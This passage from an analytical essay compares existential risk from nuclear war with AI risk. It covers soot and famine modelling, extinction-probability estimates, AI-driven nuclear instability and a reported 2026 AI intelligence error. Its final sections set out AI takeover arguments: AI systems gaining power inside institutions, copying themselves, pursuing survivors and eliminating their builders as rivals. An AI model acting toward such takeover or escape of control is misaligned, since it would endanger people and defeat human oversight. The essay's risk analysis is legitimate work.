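| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
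| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C on average, and the four crops yield 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. Even that would be the largest drop since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cools by almost 15°C and the harvest falls by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than today in the last ice age. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reports similar simulations of a full-scale war in which sunlight at the surface drops by about 75 percent and rainfall by 58 percent.

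The famine figures assume that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing, and that farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places. The study leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops, seaweed, mushrooms and protein grown from gas, which could save lives. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage to crops, which could add to the deaths. Trade would help a great deal in the smaller wars. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if countries shared it all equally, wasted none and gave people the grain that now feeds livestock.

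In the worst case, about a billion people would still have enough to eat. Australia could grow more wheat than it needs because cooler weather would suit the crop there, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees.

The soot would also damage the ozone layer. Mills and colleagues found that 5 million tonnes could destroy between 20 and 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot to estimate the additional deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Skin cancer is an unlikely cause of extinction because it usually takes years to develop and mostly kills older people, but the harm to crops could matter more.

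### The dispute over soot

Critics of these results mostly dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The argument began with *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock and colleagues, 2007), which found that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on subtropical cities could cool the world for years. Those bombs would have less than 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals at the time. Alan Robock and Brian Toon lead the university group that has done much of the work since, including the famine study.

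In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires from the same war between India and Pakistan, with fifty 15-kiloton weapons on each side. The team works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that Robock's group had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

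The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at altitudes of 9 to 13 kilometres, and got cooling similar to that in earlier studies. So the two groups largely agree about how soot affects the climate once it is high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a crowded city.

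Robock's group replied that the area the Los Alamos team modelled held too little fuel, more like a suburb than a city centre, and that the wind was too strong for a firestorm to form. The group also objected that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes and used dry air, which left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud. That heat would push smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and said that their wind, at 2.4 metres a second, was gentle enough for a firestorm. They agreed that the effect of clouds needed more work. In one run with much more fuel, the fires gave off about 24 million tonnes of soot, but only about 1.5 million reached the stratosphere.

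*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a separate simulation published between the two, found that the soot would affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work, and that the amount of fuel on the ground was a key uncertainty. According to ZME Science, the study estimated 1 to 1.5°C of cooling if dense city centres burned and almost none if the fires were in suburbs. The amount of fuel therefore seems decisive, and better surveys of real cities could reduce the uncertainty about it.

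Each side also suspects the other's motives, though these suspicions are not evidence about how high smoke rises. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling and weapons-laboratory scientists have generally doubted it, much as they did in the 1980s. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because weapons designed for a first strike lose much of their purpose if a successful strike would starve the country that launched it. Scouras reports the opposite suspicion, that some nuclear-winter researchers have let their opposition to nuclear weapons influence their work.

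The National Academies committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models, left out fallout as instructed, and mostly avoided saying which group was more credible. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and is especially large for the fires and for how people would react. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and fire protection have changed. The committee recommended that many teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

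The review also suggests that the worst scenario in the famine study is very large for today's arsenals. The largest war the committee considered uses 2,000 warheads, and the committee thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. In the famine study's worst scenario, 4,400 warheads hit cities alone, which is more than the nine nuclear states now have deployed in total. States could bring more warheads out of storage, but a war on that scale is close to an upper limit for now.

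The soot dispute affects the estimated death toll much more than the risk of extinction. If Robock's group is right, billions would starve, but its simulations still leave about a billion people with enough food. Famine would kill far fewer people if the Los Alamos group is right.

### How few people could recover

The world has about 8.2 billion people. If a war and the famine after it killed 99 percent of them, 82 million would be left, about as many as live in Germany. If 99.99 percent died, 820,000 would be left. The 2022 tournament counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, which would require more than 99.9999 percent of people to die.

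Nobody knows how few survivors would be enough for humanity to recover. Conservation biologists use a rule of thumb that a population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to stay adaptable over many generations. The total population has to be several times larger, since not everyone has children. Human history suggests that small groups can do well. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand in the thirteenth century probably numbered in the hundreds, and their descendants spread across the country. Some geneticists infer from modern DNA that our ancestors' breeding population fell to about 1,300 some 900,000 years ago, though others dispute the method.

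These numbers concern only genetics, and survivors would have other problems. The Polynesian settlers knew how to farm and fish without imported fuel, and they arrived in a healthy environment. A few thousand office workers in a ruined city would be much worse off. Survival would also depend on how people were spread out. If 820,000 people lived in a thousand isolated groups, many of the groups might die out, but no single epidemic or bad harvest could reach them all. Even if extinction is ruled out, existential risk also depends on whether the survivors could rebuild an industrial civilization.

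### The case for a very low probability

Ladish estimates that even a full-scale nuclear war would have less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. He thinks nuclear winter accounts for most of that risk, and gives three reasons why the risk is low. First, even with 150 million tonnes of soot, some farming would still be possible near the equator, and small groups could live on stored food for years while they found new sources. Second, he finds the Los Alamos team more convincing on soot. Third, he says American officials who plan for nuclear war know about nuclear winter and could avoid targeting cities.

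The last reason is weak. Ladish spoke to some of these officials and found them well aware of the danger, but Scouras says that the Department of Defense doesn't take nuclear winter into account in its policy or planning, and even argues that the prospect of it strengthens deterrence. The first reason is much better, since it holds even if Ladish is wrong about soot. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 study of the 150-million-tonne scenario, accepted the severe cooling and still put the chance that it would cause extinction between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

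Ladish's figure applies only if a full-scale war happens. If the chance of one this century were 10 percent, his upper limit would put the overall risk of extinction below 0.1 percent, which is Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. The nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament were more worried, and their medians suggest they expected about 7 percent of nuclear catastrophes to kill everyone. The modelling offers little support for a number that high.

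Ord knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and he saw no "solid story" of how such a war could permanently end civilization. He doesn't treat this as proof that neither can happen, and his estimate of 1 in 1,000 allows for pathways that nobody has found.

### Grilo's calculation

Vasco Grilo, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, gets a far lower figure of 5.93 in a trillion per year by combining two estimates. One, based on 111 statistical models he fitted to deaths in past wars, puts the yearly chance that a war causes extinction at about 6 in 100 trillion.

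The other estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- a 1.31 percent chance each year that someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war, based on a forecasting website's prediction for the period to 2050;
- a 4.22 percent chance that the war then leaves the world unable to grow enough food;
- a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that humanity dies out as a result.

Together they give about 5.5 in 10 billion. Grilo then takes the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product.

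The second probability takes the soot dispute into account. Grilo simulated a million wars, varying the number of warheads, the share aimed at cities and the soot from each kiloton. He drew on two estimates for the soot from each kiloton, which differ by a factor of nearly 70. He counted the world as short of food only if more than about 84 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere.

The third number has much less support. Grilo chose 1 in 1,000,000 because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A reader objected that this is the lifespan of a species under all conditions, while the calculation should use the chance of extinction for a starving species. The reader added that, by Grilo's reasoning, nuclear war would add no risk at all, since humanity would have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying out each year with or without it. Grilo answered that people are so much better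 protected than other mammals that only a food shortage would put them in the position of a typical species. He also thought his number was consistent with Oman's estimate, given that his threshold for a food shortage is well below 150 million tonnes.

The ingenious answer doesn't justify the number. If the third probability were 1 in 100, Ladish's ceiling for a full-scale war, the three would multiply to about 5.5 in a million per year, or 0.05 percent over a century, which is close to the superforecasters' 0.074 percent. So Grilo and the superforecasters may not disagree much about how likely a war is or how much soot it would produce. Most of the gap could come from the third probability and from Grilo's decision to average his result with a much lower estimate. An ordinary average of his two estimates would have been 47 times higher than the geometric mean he used.

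Other readers objected that such a tiny estimate depends heavily on the model being right. In 2007 some financial models put the chance of large losses on mortgage securities at practically zero, and the losses came soon afterwards. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the true yearly risk is above 1 in 100,000, the best overall estimate can't be below 1 in a million. Grilo replied that a hard problem makes an estimate more uncertain, but not necessarily too low, and that he had already allowed for unknown dangers. His reply is reasonable, but an estimate of a few in a trillion leaves almost no room for error in the model.

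Grilo's comparison with AI has a similar weakness. He starts from the same mammal species lifespan and then raises the yearly risk tenfold, to 0.001 percent, largely on judgment. By his estimates, AI is about 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction in a given year. Over a century, though, his AI figure adds up to about 0.1 percent, the same as Ord's figure for nuclear war.

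### Reasons for doubt

Most of the reassuring arguments are about today's arsenals, which could grow back towards their Cold War size. Ten times as many warheads would not make a nuclear winter ten times worse, because cities contain a limited amount of fuel and, as the National Academies point out, extra smoke makes less difference once the sky is dark. But a larger war could hit more countries, including some that would otherwise have been refuges.

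Engineers could also design warheads whose fallout would make land uninhabitable for months or years, so a few weeks in a shelter would no longer be enough. Ladish thinks an arsenal that could cover the whole earth with such fallout would cost about as much as the largest today and would serve no military purpose. Russia has claimed to have a 100-megaton underwater weapon that it might use in this way, though Ladish doubts it would build many. This danger depends on a government wanting to kill everyone, including its own people, or being willing to threaten to do so.

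A nuclear war might also do the most damage in combination with another threat. A country that was losing might release biological weapons after the war had already wrecked the laboratories and hospitals needed to respond. Grilo asked for evidence that this was likely, but there is little, because states keep biological weapons programmes secret. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey from 2025, considers it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly but says it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. He also thinks the most plausible routes to extinction from engineered diseases may involve several causes at once. An AI could be one of those causes, and a RAND study of AI and extinction considers whether an AI could use nuclear weapons to cause human extinction.

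The deepest doubt is about the science. Scouras explains that the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and spent billions of dollars studying their effects, mainly to learn how to destroy military targets, so it knows a good deal about blast and craters and much less about fire. In 1962, a test high above the Pacific produced an unexpectedly strong electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment. Radiation from the test gradually destroyed the commercial satellites in low orbit. A treaty banned such tests the following year. Scouras says that nobody knows whether such a pulse would bring down a country's electricity grid, and that researchers have never adequately studied the social, political and economic effects of a nuclear war. Researchers did not recognize the possibility of nuclear winter until almost four decades after Hiroshima.

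Scouras concludes that researchers can estimate only a lower limit on the harm, and that the true consequences may be much worse. This is hard to reconcile with his certainty that humanity would survive, since a lower limit can't rule out extinction. The better argument for survival is that about a billion people still have food in models of the most severe nuclear winter. The models would have to be wrong about almost all of those people, on every continent and island, for fewer than 5,000 to remain.

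## Does the ranking change with what is counted?

A nuclear war would very probably leave survivors, so anyone who counts only extinctions has good reason to rank AI first. The ranking is much less certain for people who count deaths, include the long aftermath of a war, or attribute to AI a nuclear war that it helped start.

### Expected deaths

Suppose that AI has a 0.4 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people this century, and that nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of killing a tenth of them. Multiplying each probability by its death toll gives about 33 million expected deaths from AI and 41 million from nuclear war. Nuclear war ranks first by this measure, although only AI could end humanity in this example.

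These probabilities are close to those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but the example leaves out AI disasters that most people survive and the small chance that a nuclear war kills everyone. A rough correction using the superforecasters' medians gives about 46 million expected deaths from AI and 38 million from nuclear weapons, if every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity. If nuclear catastrophes kill a fifth on average and AI ones still kill a tenth, the nuclear figure rises to about 70 million and exceeds the one for AI. Nobody knows the average toll well enough to choose between these assumptions, since estimates of famine deaths after a nuclear war range from 4 to 80 percent of humanity.

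People with higher estimates of AI risk can rank AI first without giving any weight to future generations. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent implies at least 820 million expected deaths. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would match that only if it were certain to happen. The median estimates of the tournament's specialists imply about 320 million expected deaths from AI and 106 million from nuclear weapons.

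Counting expected deaths also leaves out some of what worries people about AI. A permanent dictatorship that ruled through AI and killed nobody would add nothing to the total, though it would be an existential catastrophe.

### Adding the people not yet born

Longtermism is the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the far future, including on people not yet born. Under this view, AI ranks first again in the example, because extinction prevents all later births while a war with survivors prevents only some.

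About 130 million babies are born each year. Suppose another trillion people would be born if humanity survived, which would take about 7,700 years at that rate. A 0.4 percent chance that AI prevents all those births is an expected loss of 4 billion lives. Suppose also that the population takes two centuries to catch up after the nuclear war, with births averaging 5 percent lower during that time. The war would prevent 1.3 billion births, and a 5 percent chance of that is an expected loss of 65 million. With the deaths included, the expected loss is about 4 billion lives from AI and 106 million from nuclear war, a ratio of 38 to 1.

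Most of that gap depends on the population eventually returning to the level it would have reached without the war. If it stayed a tenth smaller for good, there would be 100 billion fewer future lives, and a 5 percent chance of that is an expected loss of 5 billion, which is more than the expected loss from AI. The longtermist case for ranking AI first therefore rests partly on the assumption that the population would recover from a nuclear war.

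The size of AI's lead also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. Ord puts the total existential risk for the next century at 1 in 6. If the risk stayed that high in every century, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries, in which fewer than 80 billion people would be born. AI would still lead in the example, but by about 3 to 1.

Some people reject the weighting altogether, perhaps because they think that nobody is harmed by never being born, or that guesses about the next ten thousand years are too weak to guide policy. On the example's numbers, the two dangers would then be about equally serious, with nuclear war slightly ahead. Neither would be negligible, since the expected deaths, averaged over the years to 2100, are about 440,000 a year from AI and 550,000 from nuclear war, compared with about 600,000 from malaria. Governments routinely spend money on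 dangers of that size, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would be enough to justify work on both.

### What could follow a nuclear war

Carl Shulman, who has long written about existential risk, thinks the usual estimates leave out most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons. He was replying to Vasco Grilo, who calculated that the chance of nuclear war causing extinction is a few in a trillion per year. Shulman agreed that direct extinction is very unlikely and that Ord's estimate is too high, but he objected that Grilo had ignored what a war could do to the civilization that survived it.

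If a war wrecked the present nuclear powers, the survivors might stop cooperating on other dangers. Shulman thinks liberal democracy owes some of its features partly to luck, so a rebuilt version might turn out worse. States might also release hidden stocks of biological weapons. Shulman also imagines a war with Russia that destroys the economies of NATO countries and their supply of computer chips. China would then dominate the world as powerful AI arrived, and one dictator's values might become permanent. All of this could happen without a severe nuclear winter. The philosopher William MacAskill has similarly suggested that the values of the civilization that recovers from a nuclear war may matter more for the far future than the chance of extinction.

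If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is 10 percent, and such a war would make a later existential catastrophe one percentage point more likely, the indirect risk is 0.1 percent, as large as Ord's whole estimate for nuclear war. An increase of four points would make it 0.4 percent, level with AI in the example above. But the indirect risk would reach Ord's 10 percent for AI only if the war made a later catastrophe certain. Shulman's argument could therefore overturn a ranking based on the superforecasters' figures, but could hardly overturn one based on Ord's.

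Ord allows for indirect harm by treating war between great powers as a "risk factor", something that makes other catastrophes more likely. In *The Precipice* he guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were sure not to fight one another. A tenth of his total estimate of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. Not all of that risk comes from nuclear weapons, since great powers could fight without them or race to build dangerous technology because they fear a war.

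Other guesses are larger still. In the comments on Ladish's essay, a reader cites two models in which a full-scale nuclear war would reduce the value of the long-term future by 7 percent and 24 percent, and thinks both too high. An earlier version of the *nuclear weapons problem profile* by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours used 30 percent. A commenter on that profile points out that such figures include changes too mild to count as existential catastrophes, such as an AI that permanently adopts slightly worse values. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with Ord's estimates.

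Grilo answered that AI, too, could do most of its existential damage without causing extinction in the near term, so leaving out indirect effects understates both dangers. Shulman replied that direct extinction makes up a much larger share of the total for AI than for nuclear war. Grilo also pointed out that his data on past wars included soldiers' deaths from disease and hunger, which cover part of the aftermath. He would not be surprised if the chance that a nuclear war leads to permanent rule through AI this century were below 1 in 100 million.

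He also complains more generally that people in these debates start with a danger that researchers can model, such as famine, and when the models show that it is unlikely to kill everyone, they turn to something nobody can model, such as the values of a later civilization. He is right about the pattern, but a danger that is hard to model can still be large. Grilo's 1 in 100 million is a guess. If the chance of war is 10 percent, it implies that fewer than one full-scale nuclear war in ten million would lead to such a regime, and the history of smaller wars can't justify that much confidence.

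Grilo is more persuasive about how to spend money. He argues that if the main worry is permanent dictatorship, it would be a suspicious coincidence for the best remedy to be a programme designed to prevent nuclear war or feed people afterwards. Research on dictatorship itself would probably do more. Shulman accepts much of this in practice. He has favoured giving nuclear projects unrelated to AI less than 1 percent of the extra money he would give to work on AI, because he considers the AI risks larger, more neglected and easier to reduce. He puts AI far ahead even though his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is much higher than Grilo's.

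The indirect effects could also lower the risk. A war that destroyed chip factories would delay advanced AI, which might give the survivors more time to make it safe. Ladish agrees with one of his critics that it is very hard to know whether such a huge event would make the far future better or worse.

### Whether a collapsed civilization would recover

That critic, a reader named Max, had objected that Ladish considered only whether a war would kill everyone, at once or through starvation within about twenty years. Max argued that if the survivors could never rebuild an industrial society, the war would already be an existential catastrophe. They would also be unable to deflect an asteroid or deal with other natural threats that a richer civilization could survive. Ladish answered that people would keep the most important survival technologies and regain the rest fairly quickly. Max agreed,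 but he was much less sure of this than he was that a war wouldn't kill everyone at once.

There are good reasons to expect some recovery. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied the question, describes a "grace period" in which survivors could live on stored supplies while learning to produce their own. Libraries would survive in many towns, and the ruins would contain more refined metal than any ancient society had.

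Rebuilding industry may be the hardest step in a recovery. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could do it again, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once. It depended on coal, and later oil, that people could reach with simple tools, and much of that supply has since been burned. Survivors might use charcoal, water power and the remaining surface coal, and they would already know that engines and electricity were possible. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, because researchers have studied the question little in detail.

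How long a population takes to recover from a catastrophe also matters. One of Grilo's readers argued that an event that killed 99 percent of people is much more likely than sudden extinction, and might leave the rest so fragile that the last human dies of "something quite ordinary". That danger would be brief if the population recovered within two centuries, but a population that stayed small for ten thousand years would have to survive many droughts and epidemics.

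Grilo goes further and argues that even human extinction might not be final. The earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and he assumes that an equally capable species would take 132 million years to evolve on average. The chance that none would evolve in that time would then be about 0.05 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the average comes from a single case, the 66 million years between the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and the present. That history doesn't show that evolution tends to produce a species capable of running a civilization.

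In Grilo's view, AI is different because it would still be there after humanity was gone, and no successor would regain control. That is a strong reason to treat an AI takeover as more permanent than a nuclear war, but it applies less well to misuse. If someone used AI to design a disease that killed nine people in ten, the survivors would face much the same task as the survivors of a nuclear war, though their buildings and machines would still be standing.

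### How AI could make a nuclear war more likely

A state has second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive a first attack and retaliate. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide it mainly because an enemy can't find them. AI could make them easier to find by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and drones that human analysts would miss. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and says AI might also locate every mobile launcher or help build a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that autonomous weapons might attack command centres and nuclear weapons too quickly for the other side to respond.

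No state is publicly known to be able to track its rivals' submarines this well, but the fear that one could may itself be dangerous. A government that expected to lose its weapons in a first attack would have a reason to launch them at the first warning, let more junior officers fire them, or build many more. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, made this point in a 2018 World Economic Forum article: "Autonomous systems don't need to kill people to undermine stability".

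AI could also help states build larger arsenals. One reader of Ladish's essay estimated that if the United States and China spent as large a share of their economies on the military as the superpowers did in the 1950s, and put half of that into nuclear forces, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. Over a decade, their warheads could number in the millions. The numbers could be higher still if AI and robots greatly sped up economic growth.

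Decision time is already short, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would shorten it further. Two American analysts, Lowther and McGiffin, suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated system based on AI to respond in time. The argument for it is that an enemy would gain nothing by striking quickly. Very few scholars support such a system, because it would remove the person who might recognize a false alarm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an AI programmed to assume the other side was acting rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

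Governments have taken a first step against full automation. In 2024 China and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Chinese experts still worry that AI will weaken deterrence and speed up escalation, according to SIPRI (2026). Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recommends extending the commitment to all nuclear states. It also notes that peacetime data may differ greatly from crisis data, so a system that works well in peacetime could fail when leaders most need it.

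A promise about the final decision does not cover the information given to the person who makes it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in sensors, intelligence work and conventional forces could give leaders false confidence in their information. Something similar happened in 2026, though in an operation that didn't involve nuclear forces.

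### The Chinese ship

On September 18, 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report written with the help of AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The false report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to CNN, it caused alarm because it described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

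Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like normal analysis. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

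The account relies on four anonymous sources. One said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgment about what China would have done. Schuler notes that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

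In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. This greatly overstates the danger, because extinction would have required China to respond to the boarding with force, the fighting to become nuclear, and the war to kill everyone, which is very unlikely according to models of nuclear winter. The incident is better evidence of how such a conflict could start. A chatbot's error passed through a military organisation and led it to send armed forces against a nuclear power, even though people made every decision. People also caught the error, but only after the aircraft had taken off. CNN found that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

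### Slovic and Lin

Two weeks later, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argue that current AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war while people remain formally in charge, because the systems would put more pressure on people's already poor judgment.

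Their main example is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and prevent any more deaths among American troops. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6 percent of them preferred it to continuing the war. Among those who read that it would kill 2 million, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent.

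The researchers later showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but the share who chose either strike rose to 40 percent, because the smaller one looked moderate by comparison. Slovic and Lin apply this finding to presidents, who also choose from options that other people prepare.

Nobody in the experiment received false information, so more accurate AI would not remove this problem. Slovic and Lin think AI could make it worse by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In one hypothetical case, an AI correctly detects missile launchers moving, and a worried official suspects the other side is preparing to act. Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their worst impulses, even when AI adds to the pressure.

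The experiment shows that many people would accept a nuclear strike for bad reasons. It doesn't measure how AI would affect such decisions, because no participant used AI. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, not leaders in a crisis. The claim that AI would make such decisions worse is plausible, and the case of the Chinese ship gives it some support, but the size of the effect is unknown.

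Slovic and Lin expect humans to make the decision, as does the military analyst Peter W. Singer in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, though his view seems to be the opposite of theirs. If a president ordered a strike after reading a false report from a chatbot, Singer's title and theirs could both be accurate, and the dispute would be about what to blame.

### Where to count a war that AI helped to cause

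The ranking can reverse depending on whether nuclear wars that would not have happened without AI are counted under AI or under nuclear weapons. If such wars make up one percentage point of the earlier 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, they account for about 8 million expected deaths. The other four points account for 33 million, the same as the 0.4 percent chance that AI kills everyone directly. The table shows expected deaths in millions.

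| Category for nuclear wars that AI caused | AI | Nuclear weapons | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons only | 33 | 41 | 74 |
| AI only | 41 | 33 | 74 |
| Both | 41 | 41 | 82 |

The dangers are the same in every row. The sum in the last row is too high because it includes 8 million deaths twice.

Nuclear wars caused by AI can reasonably be counted under both headings for some purposes. A government considering limits on military AI should count them among the harms of AI, because the limits might prevent them, and a government considering deep cuts in warheads should count them among the harms of nuclear weapons for the same reason. But it is a mistake to add the two totals together, or to compare an AI total that includes these wars with a nuclear total that leaves them out.

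Published forecasts may already overlap in this way. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament considered AI-driven nuclear disasters when estimating nuclear risk, while the AI question covered extinction by any route. Shulman's imagined dictatorship raises the same difficulty, since a nuclear war would bring the dictator to power and AI would keep him there.

If only extinction is counted, it hardly matters whether nuclear wars caused by AI are classed as AI risk or nuclear risk. Even if each nuclear war in the example had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, which is Ladish's upper limit for a full-scale war, counting the wars that AI caused as AI risk would raise the risk of extinction from AI only from 0.4 to 0.41 percent and lower the risk from nuclear weapons from 0.05 to 0.04 percent.

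## What difference does it make that a warhead has no goals?

Many people who rank AI above nuclear weapons point out that a warhead has no agency, which is the capacity to pursue a goal by choosing actions and adapting them to obstacles. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A nuclear weapon does harm only when people decide to use it.
2. Once it has exploded, it can't adapt, copy itself or look for survivors, so the damage comes to an end.
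3. A capable AI could have a goal that conflicts with human survival, and could adapt, copy itself and go after survivors in order to achieve it.
4. The harm from such an AI would therefore have no natural stopping point short of everyone's death.

The argument concerns how bad the worst case would be, so using it to rank the two dangers also requires an estimate of how likely such an AI is.

A calculation shows why it matters whether a threat goes after survivors. Suppose humanity lived in a thousand isolated communities, and a disaster gave each one, independently, a 99 percent chance of dying out. About ten communities would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be only about 1 in 23,000. If something then struck the survivors just as hard, the chance that nobody was left would rise to about 90 percent. Real communities would not be independent, since a nuclear winter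 would hit them all at once. Even so, a threat that can come back for the survivors may be far more dangerous than one that strikes once.

### Two versions of the argument

The best-known short version of the argument comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus* (2024). He says that people who invent an atom bomb still decide which cities to bomb, but an AI starts to make such decisions itself. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can decide whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

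Harari worries about AI "bureaucrats" inside banks, hospitals and armies, and does not expect robots to rebel. In Gardels' *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, Harari says that films about robot rebellions have made people complacent, because they look around, see no killer robots and conclude that all is well. He argues that a top tax lawyer would be helpless on the savannah but has great power inside the American legal system, and that an AI could gain power in the same way without building anything. He accepts that people could shut down a single program that tried to launch nuclear missiles, but says they could not shut down every army, hospital and school that had come to depend on AI.

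In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a bookseller's website, Harari adds that nuclear technology posed one major threat that everyone could imagine, while AI creates hundreds, including new kinds of financial crisis and religious cults led by AI. Most of these would leave people alive, so his argument gives more reason to fear loss of control than extinction.

His example from war is also less clear than his slogan. Israel used AI to find targets in Gaza. Some people told Harari that officers simply bombed what the AI selected, while others told him that analysts checked each target thoroughly, and he did not know whom to believe.

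Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a fuller and more frightening argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Soares is its president. According to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that people who build an AI much more capable than humans will lose control of it by default, and that everyone will then die. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments soon take aggressive action.

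In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list ten differences between nuclear weapons and superintelligence. Several concern agency. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, do not copy or improve themselves, and do not make plans. A country that builds a bomb owns it, and its scientists need not fear that the bomb will outgrow them and prefer not to be owned. Others concern engineering. Physicists can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, and nobody who makes a bomb in a laboratory can deploy 100,000 copies a week later.

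Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that AI could in principle be easier to control than a nuclear reactor, because people who fully understood an AI could choose much about how it thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But they say that nobody is anywhere near that understanding, and that humanity would get only one attempt at superintelligence, whereas engineers can learn from a reactor that explodes.

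The two versions differ most over why people would die. Harari describes many systems that gradually take over decisions, with no plan to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to want things that require matter and energy. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, they write that humans evolved with no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet dig huge pits because metal is useful for so many purposes. An AI might likewise use up what people need to live, and Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that people would die as a side effect. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he adds that a superintelligence would also have a motive to remove the people who built it, because they could build a second one that might be a real rival.

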